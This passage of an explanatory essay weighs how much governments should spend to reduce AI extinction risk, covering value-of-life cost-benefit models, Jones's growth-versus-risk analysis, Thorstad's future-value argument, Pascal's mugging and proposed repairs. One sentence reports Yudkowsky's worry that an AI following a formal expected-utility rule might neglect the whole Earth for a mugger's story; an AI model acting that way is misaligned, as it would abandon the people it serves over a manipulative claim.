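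How much a measure would reduce the risk, which the example put at a fifth, may be harder to estimate in practice than the risk itself. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such natural baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. It is often unclear whether a forecaster who says 3 percent is assuming that this work continues, increases or stops. A low estimate may even assume the same precautions that someone wants to use it to argue against. If the measure in the example removed only a thousandth of the risk, the risk would have to be above 12.5 percent to justify it, which is higher than most of the AI experts' estimates. A government cannot learn from the tournament's extinction figures which of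 those two effects to expect.

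## What cost-benefit analysis says about extinction

A government that knows how much a safety measure would reduce the risk still has to decide what the reduction is worth. For road safety and air pollution, officials use cost-benefit analysis, in which they put a price on the deaths a rule would prevent and compare the total with the rule's cost. Several economists and philosophers have applied the same method to extinction.

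### The value of a statistical life

The price comes from the value of a statistical life, which is what people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists estimate such figures by asking people what they would pay, looking at what they spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or comparing wages in dangerous and safe jobs.

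American agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, based mainly on wages. If an AI safety measure cut the risk of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points, it would prevent 330,000 expected deaths among the 330 million people in the United States. At $10 million each, that is worth about $3.3 trillion to that country alone, or $10,000 per person.

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, reasoned in this way in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid*, in Resources, gives his rough formula for how much to spend as the cost of the disaster multiplied by its probability. Strictly, this is the most anyone should pay to remove the risk completely. Posner wanted to show that the United States, which then spent about $4 million a year on detecting asteroids, spent too little on them.

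In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) also used asteroids as his example but counted the value of all future human lives. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, he found that people could reduce the danger for about $2.50 per year of life saved.

Counting future lives can also produce absurd budgets. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reports a calculation that assumes 3 quadrillion future people and values each life at only $50,000. Those figures would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year to prevent an asteroid strike, more than nine times the world's economic output. The implied chance of a strike is 1 in 200,000 a year. With the same chance and value per life, but counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the limit falls to $2 billion a year, which is affordable and still 500 times the detection budget that bothered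 Posner.

### A case that ignores the far future

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley asked what a US government that cares only about its own citizens should spend to prevent catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They used Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17 percent per century, or 1.85 percent per decade. An average American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is then about 1 percent, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

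They proposed a package of measures that includes vaccine prototypes, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expected it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Because a catastrophe by their definition kills at least 5 of the world's 9 billion people, each American's risk falls by 5/9 of that amount, which saves about 181,500 American lives on average. They valued each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and got $1.27 trillion. Then they assumed that the government pays everything at the start and benefits only after ten years, and discounted the benefit by 7 percent a year:

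$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup> = $646 billion.

So the package passes the cost-benefit test even on deliberately unfavourable assumptions. About 80 percent of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, alone exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley think it more reasonable to assume a 0.5-point cut in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent. On those assumptions, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

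The most doubtful number is the cut of 0.1 percentage points, which they defend mainly by calling it a low bar. On the unfavourable assumptions, the package stops being worthwhile if the cut is below about 0.06 percentage points. If Ord's estimates are ten times too high and the package removes the same share of the smaller risk, the benefit is only $65 billion, too little to justify the package.

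The package is also mostly about pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley can base that part of their case on past experience. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Reducing the yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost. Nobody can make the same argument for AI, because there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

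But the AI part is cheap, at no more than $10 billion over the decade. On the same unfavourable assumptions, that sum is worth spending if it lowers the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000. If Ord is right about AI, removing less than 0.2 percent of the risk would be enough. If the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent by 2100 is right, the money would have to remove about 3 percent. Both reductions seem achievable, although nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk. If they are, general principles justify the research on either estimate.

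### How much risk is growth worth?

Funding research is easier to justify than giving up a technology. The Stanford economist Jones (2023) asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth.

In Jones's simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI therefore gains 0.10 of a year's consumption and loses an expected 0.01 × 6 = 0.06, so it is worthwhile. As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to their consumption. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the gain and the loss are then equal.

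How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, people should use the AI for 40 years. They would end up 55 times as rich, with a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. If utility instead has a ceiling, in Jones's main example they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the loss is 0.12 from the beginning, so they should never start.

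Jones also considered a single gamble. People either adopt AI and face a one-time, immediate risk of extinction, or do without it and have economic growth of 2 percent a year. The table shows the highest risk they should accept.

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
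| Slowly, with almost no ceiling on utility | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster, with a ceiling | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still, with a ceiling | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Economists usually assume a ceiling on how much wealth can improve a life, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and a person who might gain a hundred years has good reason to risk some of the years he already has. For a developer defending a 10 percent risk to people now alive, whether AI will cure diseases therefore matters far more than whether it will make people rich.

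All these cutoffs assume that people must choose between AI now and no AI ever. Jones says it may be better to delay until safety work has reduced the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post that adds pauses and other sources of growth to his model, finds that growth without AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk. Longer lives are also a weaker reason to accept the risk if medicine would improve anyway, or if a safer AI could bring the same cures ten years later, although people who are already 80 may not live long enough to benefit from the delayed cures.

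### How much of GDP should go to safety?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that companies will build advanced AI and asked how much people should spend on making it safer. He compared the danger with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of people, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the annual US GDP per person of about $85,000.

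In his main case, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over the next ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Counting only people now alive, he calculates that they should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for the decade. The figure falls to 8.3 percent if the risk is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of it. It rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation the size of the present one. When Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, the average was 8.1 percent of GDP. In about a third of the runs, the best amount was zero because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

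These percentages look much too high by Jones's own figures. He calculates that removing the 1 percent risk would be worth about 1.2 years of GDP, and removing the half that spending can eliminate about 0.6 years. But spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP. His March 2025 draft appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but count ten years of spending as one.

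We can check this without the model. On his assumptions, if the risk is 1 percent, spending a full year of GDP would cost each American $85,000 and lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000. Even the first dollars, which do the most good, return only about 40 cents each, so people should spend nothing on safety work this effective. The first dollars break even at a risk of about 2.5 percent. At 5 percent, the median in the survey of AI researchers, they return about $2 each.

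Jones may therefore be right that people should spend a great deal, but his main case does not show it. The result depends most on how well the money works, and he had to choose a number for that without data. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $8,500, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.085 percentage points. If the risk is 1 percent, that is less than a tenth of it, and a good research programme might achieve it. In January 2026 Jones told Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

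### When the expected loss is infinite

Other critics think the method itself fails for extinction. *Defending the Only Home That We Have Ever Known*, an article on asteroid defense, supports ordinary risk assessment for aircraft and power plants. But it warns that the method begins to break down for very unlikely events that could end humanity, because one could argue that the loss is infinite.

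Martin Weitzman, whose argument about climate change LessWrong members had discussed in 2010, gave this worry a mathematical form in 2009 with what he called the dismal theorem. Suppose that as consumption falls towards zero, utility falls without limit, so that halving a person's consumption doubles how bad her situation is. Suppose also that the chance of consumption halving once is 1/2, the chance of it halving exactly twice is 1/4, the chance of exactly three times is 1/8, and so on. Each step is half as likely as the one before and twice as bad, so each adds the same amount to the expected loss:

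½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The total is infinite and would stay infinite even if we multiplied all the probabilities by one in a billion. Any sacrifice that lowered the probabilities even slightly would seem worth making. But if each step were a quarter as likely as the one before, the total would be finite. A distribution has a fat tail when the probability of outcomes falls only slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman argued that we should expect fat tails when we have little data, because we can't rule out the worst possibilities.

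William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. It requires both a fat tail and a utility function that makes near-zero consumption infinitely bad. He pointed out that people do not behave as if any outcome were infinitely bad. They drive to work, for example, although they could die on the way. Weitzman accepted that a limit on the possible loss makes the answer finite, but thought the answer would then depend heavily on where economists set the limit.

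On extinction, Nordhaus has the stronger argument if we count only people now alive. Starvation may be worse than a quick death, but it can hardly be infinitely worse, and at most everyone dies. In Jones's models, a person who dies loses the value of her remaining life, which is large but finite. The dismal theorem is still a useful warning about any calculation in which the worst cases largely determine the result. It is harder to avoid if we also count a future of unlimited size, which raises the separate problem of fanaticism.

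### From small risks to the death of everyone

A more practical problem is that the value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks, usually changes of around 1 in 10,000, and scaling it up to large risks eventually gives absurd results. At $10 million per death, someone facing a 50 percent chance of dying should pay $5 million to avoid it. Very few people have that much, yet hardly anyone would accept $5 million to take on the same risk. The amount people would pay for safety and the amount they would demand to give it up can be similar for small risks, but they differ greatly for large ones.

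The price of a risk of extinction therefore depends on who has the right to decide whether to take it. If the public must pay developers to be careful, it can offer no more than it has. If developers must instead get the public's consent, the price of a 10 percent risk could be more than any company can afford. Cost-benefit analysis does not determine which starting point is fair.

The figure also may not apply when everybody dies together. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of people, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people feel the two are different, and that this could justify accepting less risk. A construction worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay expects his family to survive him, and perhaps to live on the money. We can learn little from his wage about what he would pay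 to prevent an accident that also killed his children and everyone else he knew.

Therefore, $10 million per life is probably too low for extinction. Shulman and Thornley add that the US Environmental Protection Agency has recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for accidental deaths, because cancer is a worse way to die, and they suggest doing the same for deaths from engineered pandemics and nuclear winter. In surveys by Coleman and colleagues, however, Americans ranked preventing extinction low among social issues, which suggests a lower value. But the respondents' answers were inconsistent, and a government that relied on them over evidence from people's wages and purchases would have to explain why.

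### Several catastrophes at once

Officials normally judge each project separately and approve it if its benefits exceed its costs. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) showed that this can go wrong when a society faces several major threats, because it may not be right to avert them all even if averting each one by itself would be worth the cost.

Suppose AI and a pandemic each have an independent 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and removing either risk costs 20 percent of consumption. Let utility be 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a share of today's level, and let death have a utility of 0. This is Jones's version with a ceiling on utility, and it makes a year of life today worth six times yearly consumption. If AI were the only threat, removing it would give a utility of 7 − 1/0.8 = 5.75, which is better than the expected utility of 0.95 × 6 = 5.70 from leaving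 it in place. The same is true of the pandemic. With both threats present, the choices are as follows.

| Policy | Chance of survival | Utility if people survive | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove neither risk | 90.25% | 6.00 | 5.42 |
| Remove one risk | 95% | 5.75 | 5.46 |
| Remove both risks | 100% | 5.33 | 5.33 |

An official who approved each project separately would end up with the worst of the three policies. The second project protects people as much as the first, but its 20 percent comes from people who have already become poorer and can less easily spare it.

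Martin and Pindyck applied their method to seven threats: a virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* reports that the best set to avert depends in a complicated way on how much people dislike risk and how patient they are.

This is a problem for very large budgets. If a government spent Jones's 15.8 percent on AI risk, it would have to reconsider how much it could spend on pandemics. The problem hardly affects Shulman and Thornley's package, which would cost around 0.14 percent of US GDP over the decade. It also doesn't favour special methods, because the solution is to include all the threats in one calculation.

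### Adding future generations

Government analysts usually discount future benefits. At 3 percent a year, preventing a death 500 years from now is worth about $4 today. Many philosophers reject this, since a life does not seem less valuable merely because it comes later. Without discounting, the number of possible future people can outweigh every other consideration, as it did in the asteroid calculation. Some writers conclude that even a slight reduction in existential risk has astronomical value.

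The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, argues that this does not follow. He begins with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Let each century of human life have value *v*, and let every century carry the same risk of extinction, *r*. People enjoy a century's value only if they survive it, so the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

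At a risk of 20 percent per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. Now suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leave later risks unchanged. Their chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If they survive it, they get this century and whatever follows, which is worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + … = *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

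*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

If the risk of extinction is the same every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century of survival, whether the risk is 20 percent or 0.2 percent. At 20 percent, the cut saves humanity one time in 50, and the future it saves lasts five centuries on average. At 0.2 percent, the cut saves humanity one time in 5,000, and the future lasts 500 centuries on average. People who think humanity is in great danger every century therefore cannot also assume that it has a vast future to protect.

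The same reasoning greatly reduces some familiar estimates of the number of future lives. Kent estimated 10<sup>17</sup> by assuming that humanity survives for a billion years. If the risk of extinction is just 0.1 percent per century, humanity lasts about 1,000 centuries on average. With 10 billion lives in each century, the total is 10<sup>13</sup>, or one ten-thousandth of Kent's figure.

Thorstad considers several ways the value of reducing risk could be higher. If centuries get steadily better, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century at a 20 percent risk and 50 centuries at a 0.2 percent risk. If people could permanently cut the risk in every century by a tenth, starting from 20 percent, the gain would be only five-ninths of a century. These benefits are large by ordinary standards but not astronomical.

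Reducing extinction risk becomes astronomically valuable if the risk is high now but soon falls to almost nothing. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.01 percent in every century after that. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000 centuries, and cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent is worth 200 centuries. If the risk instead stays at 20 percent for ten centuries before falling, the same cut is worth about 27 centuries, and if it stays there for twenty centuries, the cut is worth only about 3.

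Supporters of this "time of perils" hypothesis expect people to learn to control dangerous technologies. Thorstad thinks they have too little evidence. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to his work, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability that humanity will survive for a billion years. This objection is reasonable, because when people are unsure, the most favourable possibility can account for most of the expected value. Someone who gives the short time of perils only a 10 percent chance should still value the cut in this century's risk at about 20 centuries. But the case for astronomical value then relies on a forecast about the distant future, for which there is even less evidence than for the risk from AI this century.

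Caring about future people does not always favour caution, either. Jones imagines a world where the same number of people are born every year and AI would double their lifespans. This would also double the population, so someone who wants to maximise total happiness and does not discount the future should accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction. This again assumes that people can live longer only if they take the gamble now.

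### What governments can justify without the far future

Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base their policy on astronomical value, even if it is real. A government that did so could justify extreme taxes for a tiny reduction in risk, and voters would soon remove it. Shulman and Thornley claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy based on astronomical value would, because the most effective measures already pass the ordinary test and further spending achieves less and less. In one of their examples, the chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread is 10 percent, and the chance that it then destroys civilisation is also 10 percent, so the total risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability and early detection would halve the second. Whichever measure comes first removes half a percentage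 point, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point.

Refuges are an exception, since they could help a few survivors rebuild but would save hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley would fund them with money that citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year, the government could spend $1.65 billion annually.

Their claim is most convincing for cheap measures, such as AI safety research, and less so for a long pause in AI development, which could leave people now alive much worse off, especially if it delayed cures. Suppose a pause would cost each American $50,000 and lower the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $20,000 to each of them, so a government that counts only the living should reject the pause. If the loss of future generations makes extinction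 three times as bad as the deaths alone, the benefit rises to $60,000 and the pause is worthwhile. This conclusion depends on giving future people some weight, but the weight need not be astronomical.

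## Do tiny probabilities of enormous losses break expected utility?

If 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion saves 10,000 lives in expectation. Anyone who gives future people full weight therefore seems obliged to fund almost any project with even a slight chance of saving humanity. Some people accept this conclusion. Others think it shows that maximizing expected utility is a bad rule when probabilities are tiny and stakes are enormous.

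The best-known version of this worry is Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dominates an expected utility calculation. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven was reason enough to believe in God, though the mugging works even with finite rewards.

### The mugger's offer

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with about 7.6 trillion threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

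The stranger is almost certainly lying, but Yudkowsky's point was that this may not be enough to make his offer worthless. A common formal version of Occam's razor measures a hypothesis's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and halves its probability for every extra binary digit, or bit. A 20-bit hypothesis starts at about 1 in a million, and a 332-bit one at about 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>. If the stranger offered to save 10<sup>100</sup> lives, the offer would be nearly worthless if his story took well over 332 bits to describe. But he can promise 10 to the power of 10<sup>100</sup> lives instead, which takes only a few more words. To cancel that number, his story would have to take about 10<sup>100</sup> bits to describe, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. The payoff can therefore grow much faster than the probability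 shrinks.

Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to follow the formal rule would have no reason to dismiss the mugger's story, as a person would, and might neglect the whole Earth because of it. He said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he could not say what was wrong with the reasoning. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) added that the problem arises even without a mugger, because every act has some minute chance of affecting 3↑↑4 people, a smaller chance of affecting 3↑↑5, and so on. If the stakes grow faster than the chances shrink, the expected utility does not converge, much like the expected loss in Weitzman's dismal theorem.

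*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, he promises to come back tomorrow and use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his promise. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

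### What Pascal assumed

Pascal loses his wallet because of four assumptions. He maximises expected utility. His utility has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the number of happy days, so that 2,000 days are exactly twice as good as 1,000. His credence in the promise does not fall as the promise gets bigger, or at least falls more slowly than the promise grows. And he thinks that paying makes the reward more likely than keeping the money, or spending it on something else, would. (He also rejects risk aversion and any discount for later benefits, though the mugger remarks that this only makes things easier.)

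The assumption about credence is the easiest to miss. Baumann (2009), in a reply to Bostrom, compared the mugging to a game in which one player names a number and the other wins by naming a bigger one. The mugger can't lose because he hears Pascal's credence before he makes his offer. Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal avoided this problem by giving larger promises lower credence. He thought there might be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would return with 100 livres, but a much lower chance that he would return with 20,000. If Pascal's credence in a promise of *N* days were always 1/(2*N*), every promise would have an expected value of half a day, and he would keep his wallet.

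Readers of Yudkowsky's post challenged the assumption that the stranger is more likely to kill people if he doesn't get the five dollars than if he does. One asked why this should be so, since the two possibilities seem to cancel. But they would have to cancel almost perfectly. When 3↑↑↑↑3 lives are at stake, even a minute difference between the two probabilities determines which choice has the higher expected utility, and people do carry out their threats a little more often than chance would predict.

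*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat while Bostrom's offers a reward. It argued that someone who commits in advance to ignoring all blackmail can safely dismiss the threat. The policy is sensible, because people who are known never to give in attract fewer threats. But it doesn't help Pascal in Bostrom's version, because he is offered what looks like an excellent trade.

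### A mugger who cites research

Both muggers rely on magic, but the mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* is a man in a pub who wants £2 for a pint and has brought papers by Bostrom, Ord and Beckstead. If humanity survives for the billion years that the Earth stays habitable, with a billion people alive at a time, about 10 quadrillion people will live. The man claims that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that would kill everyone, and that the brewery, which also makes vaccines, needs another £2 for its electricity bill.

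A descendant of Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion, and one in a million to the claim that his £2, the price of a pint, would stop it. The combined probability is one in a quadrillion, so with 10 quadrillion lives at stake, the £2 would save ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity would probably die out from some other cause before the billion years were over, and puts the chance of this at 99 percent. The mugger divides by a hundred, which leaves a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days (the dialogue mistakenly gives 200), and Pascal buys the pint.

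Pascal gave up too much here. By Thorstad's reasoning about short futures, the pint is worth only around 20 days of life if humanity faces a 0.1 percent risk of extinction every century, and a couple of hours if the risk is 20 percent. Pascal might still consider 20 days a good exchange for the pint.

Pascal also failed to consider what else £2 could do. Shulman and Thornley expected their $400 billion package to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 2.5 in a quadrillion per dollar. At that rate, £2 spent on the package would do about six times as much good as the pint, though the comparison is rough because their catastrophes need not kill everyone. Even a strict maximiser of expected utility should therefore refuse the mugger and give the money to pandemic research. But this argument works only because the mugger claimed that relatively few lives were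 at stake. If he claims that a trillion times as many lives depend on the pint, buying it again has the higher expected utility unless Pascal's credence falls as well.

Balfour's mugger then warns that every choice will be like this. One route to the shops passes an embassy, where Pascal might crash into an envoy about to sign a peace treaty. Pascal replies that the shop on that route has soothing blue packaging, which might calm some future leader. He wants to treat the two stories as equally probable and choose the better shop. The mugger answers that their probabilities are very unlikely to be exactly equal, and that the slightest difference outweighs everything else about the shops. Pascal has no good answer, though the mugger can't tell him which shop to visit either.

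### Three repairs

One solution is to put a ceiling on utility. Suppose nothing can be better for Pascal than a million happy days. Then if he thinks the mugger has a one in 10 quadrillion chance of delivering, the offer is worth less than a billionth of a day, whatever the mugger promises. But the ceiling has to be low. If it were 10<sup>20</sup> days, the mugger could still make him an offer worth 10,000 days.

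A low ceiling on utility is more attractive for one person's happiness than for the lives of many people. Suppose the utility of *n* lives is *n*/(*n* + 10 billion), which approaches but never reaches 1. A trillion lives then have a utility of 0.990, and a thousand trillion have 0.99999. Someone with this utility function would choose a certain trillion lives over a gamble with a 98 percent chance of a thousand trillion and a 2 percent chance of none. It is hard to explain why the additional lives should count for so little when each is as happy as the first trillion, though some people will think that the choice is good judgement.

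Another solution, an old idea of Nicolaus Bernoulli's, is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Wiblin (2012), in *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either*, pointed out that this gives odd results when people work together. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million. One person has a 1 in 10 million chance of succeeding at some great project, and a hundred people working together have about a 1 in 100,000 chance. Under this rule, the hundred should go ahead as a group, but each of them deciding separately should not bother.

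Whether an outcome falls below the threshold also depends on how finely we describe it. Any particular sequence of twenty coin tosses has a probability of about 1 in a million. If someone offered a prize for every sequence containing at least one head, a person who ignored probabilities that small and considered each sequence separately would turn down a nearly certain prize. He needs a rule for grouping outcomes before he knows which probabilities are small, and Balfour's mugger could exploit the choice of rule.

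The remaining repair keeps the rule for choosing but lowers the probability of large claims. Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computation, but noticed that this would favour the theory that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop. Hanson suggested a better approach, often called a leverage penalty. In a world with *N* people, only a few can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others, so the chance that any one person is in that position should be around 1 in *N*. A bigger promise then gets a proportionally smaller probability, so the mugger gains nothing by exaggerating.

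*Pascal's Muggle* illustrates a problem with assigning such low starting probabilities. The mugger, who has promised to save 10 to the power of 10<sup>100</sup> people, tears open the sky and reveals a control panel with a button that will save them. His victim still refuses, because she would need about 10<sup>100</sup> bits of evidence to overcome the low starting probability, more than any human could take in. A few days later, a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. The equations imply that our descendants could create an equally vast number of people, so the victim has to reject them too, no matter what astronomers observe.

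The penalty is much less damaging for numbers that fit inside the known universe. Yudkowsky assumed very roughly that the galaxies could support 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of life, and gave a starting probability of about 10<sup>−68</sup> to being one of the few people who decide whether that happens. Overcoming this takes only 226 bits of evidence, and our eyes send us about a megabit every second. He ended up thinking that a penalty for leverage combined with one for complexity was the best starting point available, but he was not happy with it.

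### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reached a similar result from a more familiar problem. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably worse than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) describes how the website BeerAdvocate handles this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. By that method, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

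Karnofsky thought donors should treat estimates of a charity's value in the same way. A donor starts with a prior, which is her view of how much good such actions usually do, and then combines it with the estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the formula. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow bell curves, the answer is an average of the two, weighted by one over the square of each standard deviation. For a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate *X* whose error has a standard deviation of *s*, this gives

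adjusted value = *X*/(*s*<sup>2</sup> + 1).

Now suppose someone claims that an action has a value of 1,000, but the standard deviation of the estimate's error is also 1,000. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of one in a million. The adjusted value is 1,000/1,000,001, or about 0.001.

| Estimate | Standard deviation of its error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
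| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 500 |

In the first three rows, the error is as large as the claim, so a bigger claim is worth less. A mugger who threatens 3↑↑↑3 people should therefore worry us less than one who threatens a hundred. The last two rows show that the adjustment doesn't rule out values just because they are large. A claim of 1,000 remains impressive if good evidence supports it.

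Much of the discount comes from the bell curve, which gives an action ten standard deviations better than average a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>23</sup>. But a few projects in history, such as the eradication of smallpox, were probably better than a typical charity by much more than ten standard deviations. If values differ by factors of ten, it makes more sense to apply the formula to their logarithms, which Karnofsky also allowed. Then an estimate of 1,000 times the typical value, combined with an equally uncertain prior, comes out at about 32 times the typical value. That is still a severe discount, but many ambitious projects would still look very good.

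*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply on LessWrong, objected that Karnofsky's prior implies extremely low probabilities for some events, and that nobody has good enough reasons to be so confident. In a comment on the post, Karnofsky agreed with its title, saying he had meant to argue only against charities that rely on the size of the stakes and offer no strong argument that they can make a difference. He also denied that a very low probability is always unreasonable or impossible to overturn. If someone says she will pick a random number between 1 and 10<sup>100</sup>, we should give each number a tiny probability, but we should believe her when she tells us the result.

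He added that his prior was about how much better one action is than another, not how many lives it saves. Suppose one project has a 1 in 10<sup>10</sup> chance of saving 10<sup>30</sup> future lives, and another has a 50 percent chance of saving one person today. The first looks 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> times better. But if saving one person has even a 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> chance of making the same difference to the future, the first project is only about 200 times better. This is a good argument, and it also applies to Balfour's pint. It makes astronomical differences between projects less likely, but it doesn't show that the ordinary project is better.

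### No solution is free

The repairs all have awkward consequences, and any new repair would too. Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the view that some tiny probability of a large enough value is better than any certain modest good. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas proved that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept something else that seems wrong.

Beckstead and Thomas argue from a series of trades. Suppose you are certain to live one more happy year. Someone offers to multiply that reward by a billion if you accept a 99 percent chance of getting it. That seems a good trade, and so does each later trade that multiplies the reward by a billion again and reduces your current chance by 1 percent of its value. After 2,000 trades, you have about a 1 in 500 million chance of an unimaginably long life, and otherwise you die now. If every trade was an improvement, and a series of improvements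 leaves you better off, the last gamble is better than the certain year. Preferring such gambles is called fanaticism, or recklessness in Beckstead and Thomas's terms.

You could avoid this conclusion by refusing one of the trades. But then, at some point, you would not give up 1 percent of your chance of a reward for one any number of times greater, which is called timidity. Someone who ignores chances below 1 in a million refuses the 1,375th trade, because it would take her chance below that threshold. Someone whose utility has a ceiling refuses once she is so close to it that a reward a billion times larger hardly counts as better. The only other way out is to deny that "better than" is transitive, and say that each gamble is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first. A person with such preferences might pay for every trade and then pay again to go back to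 the first gamble.

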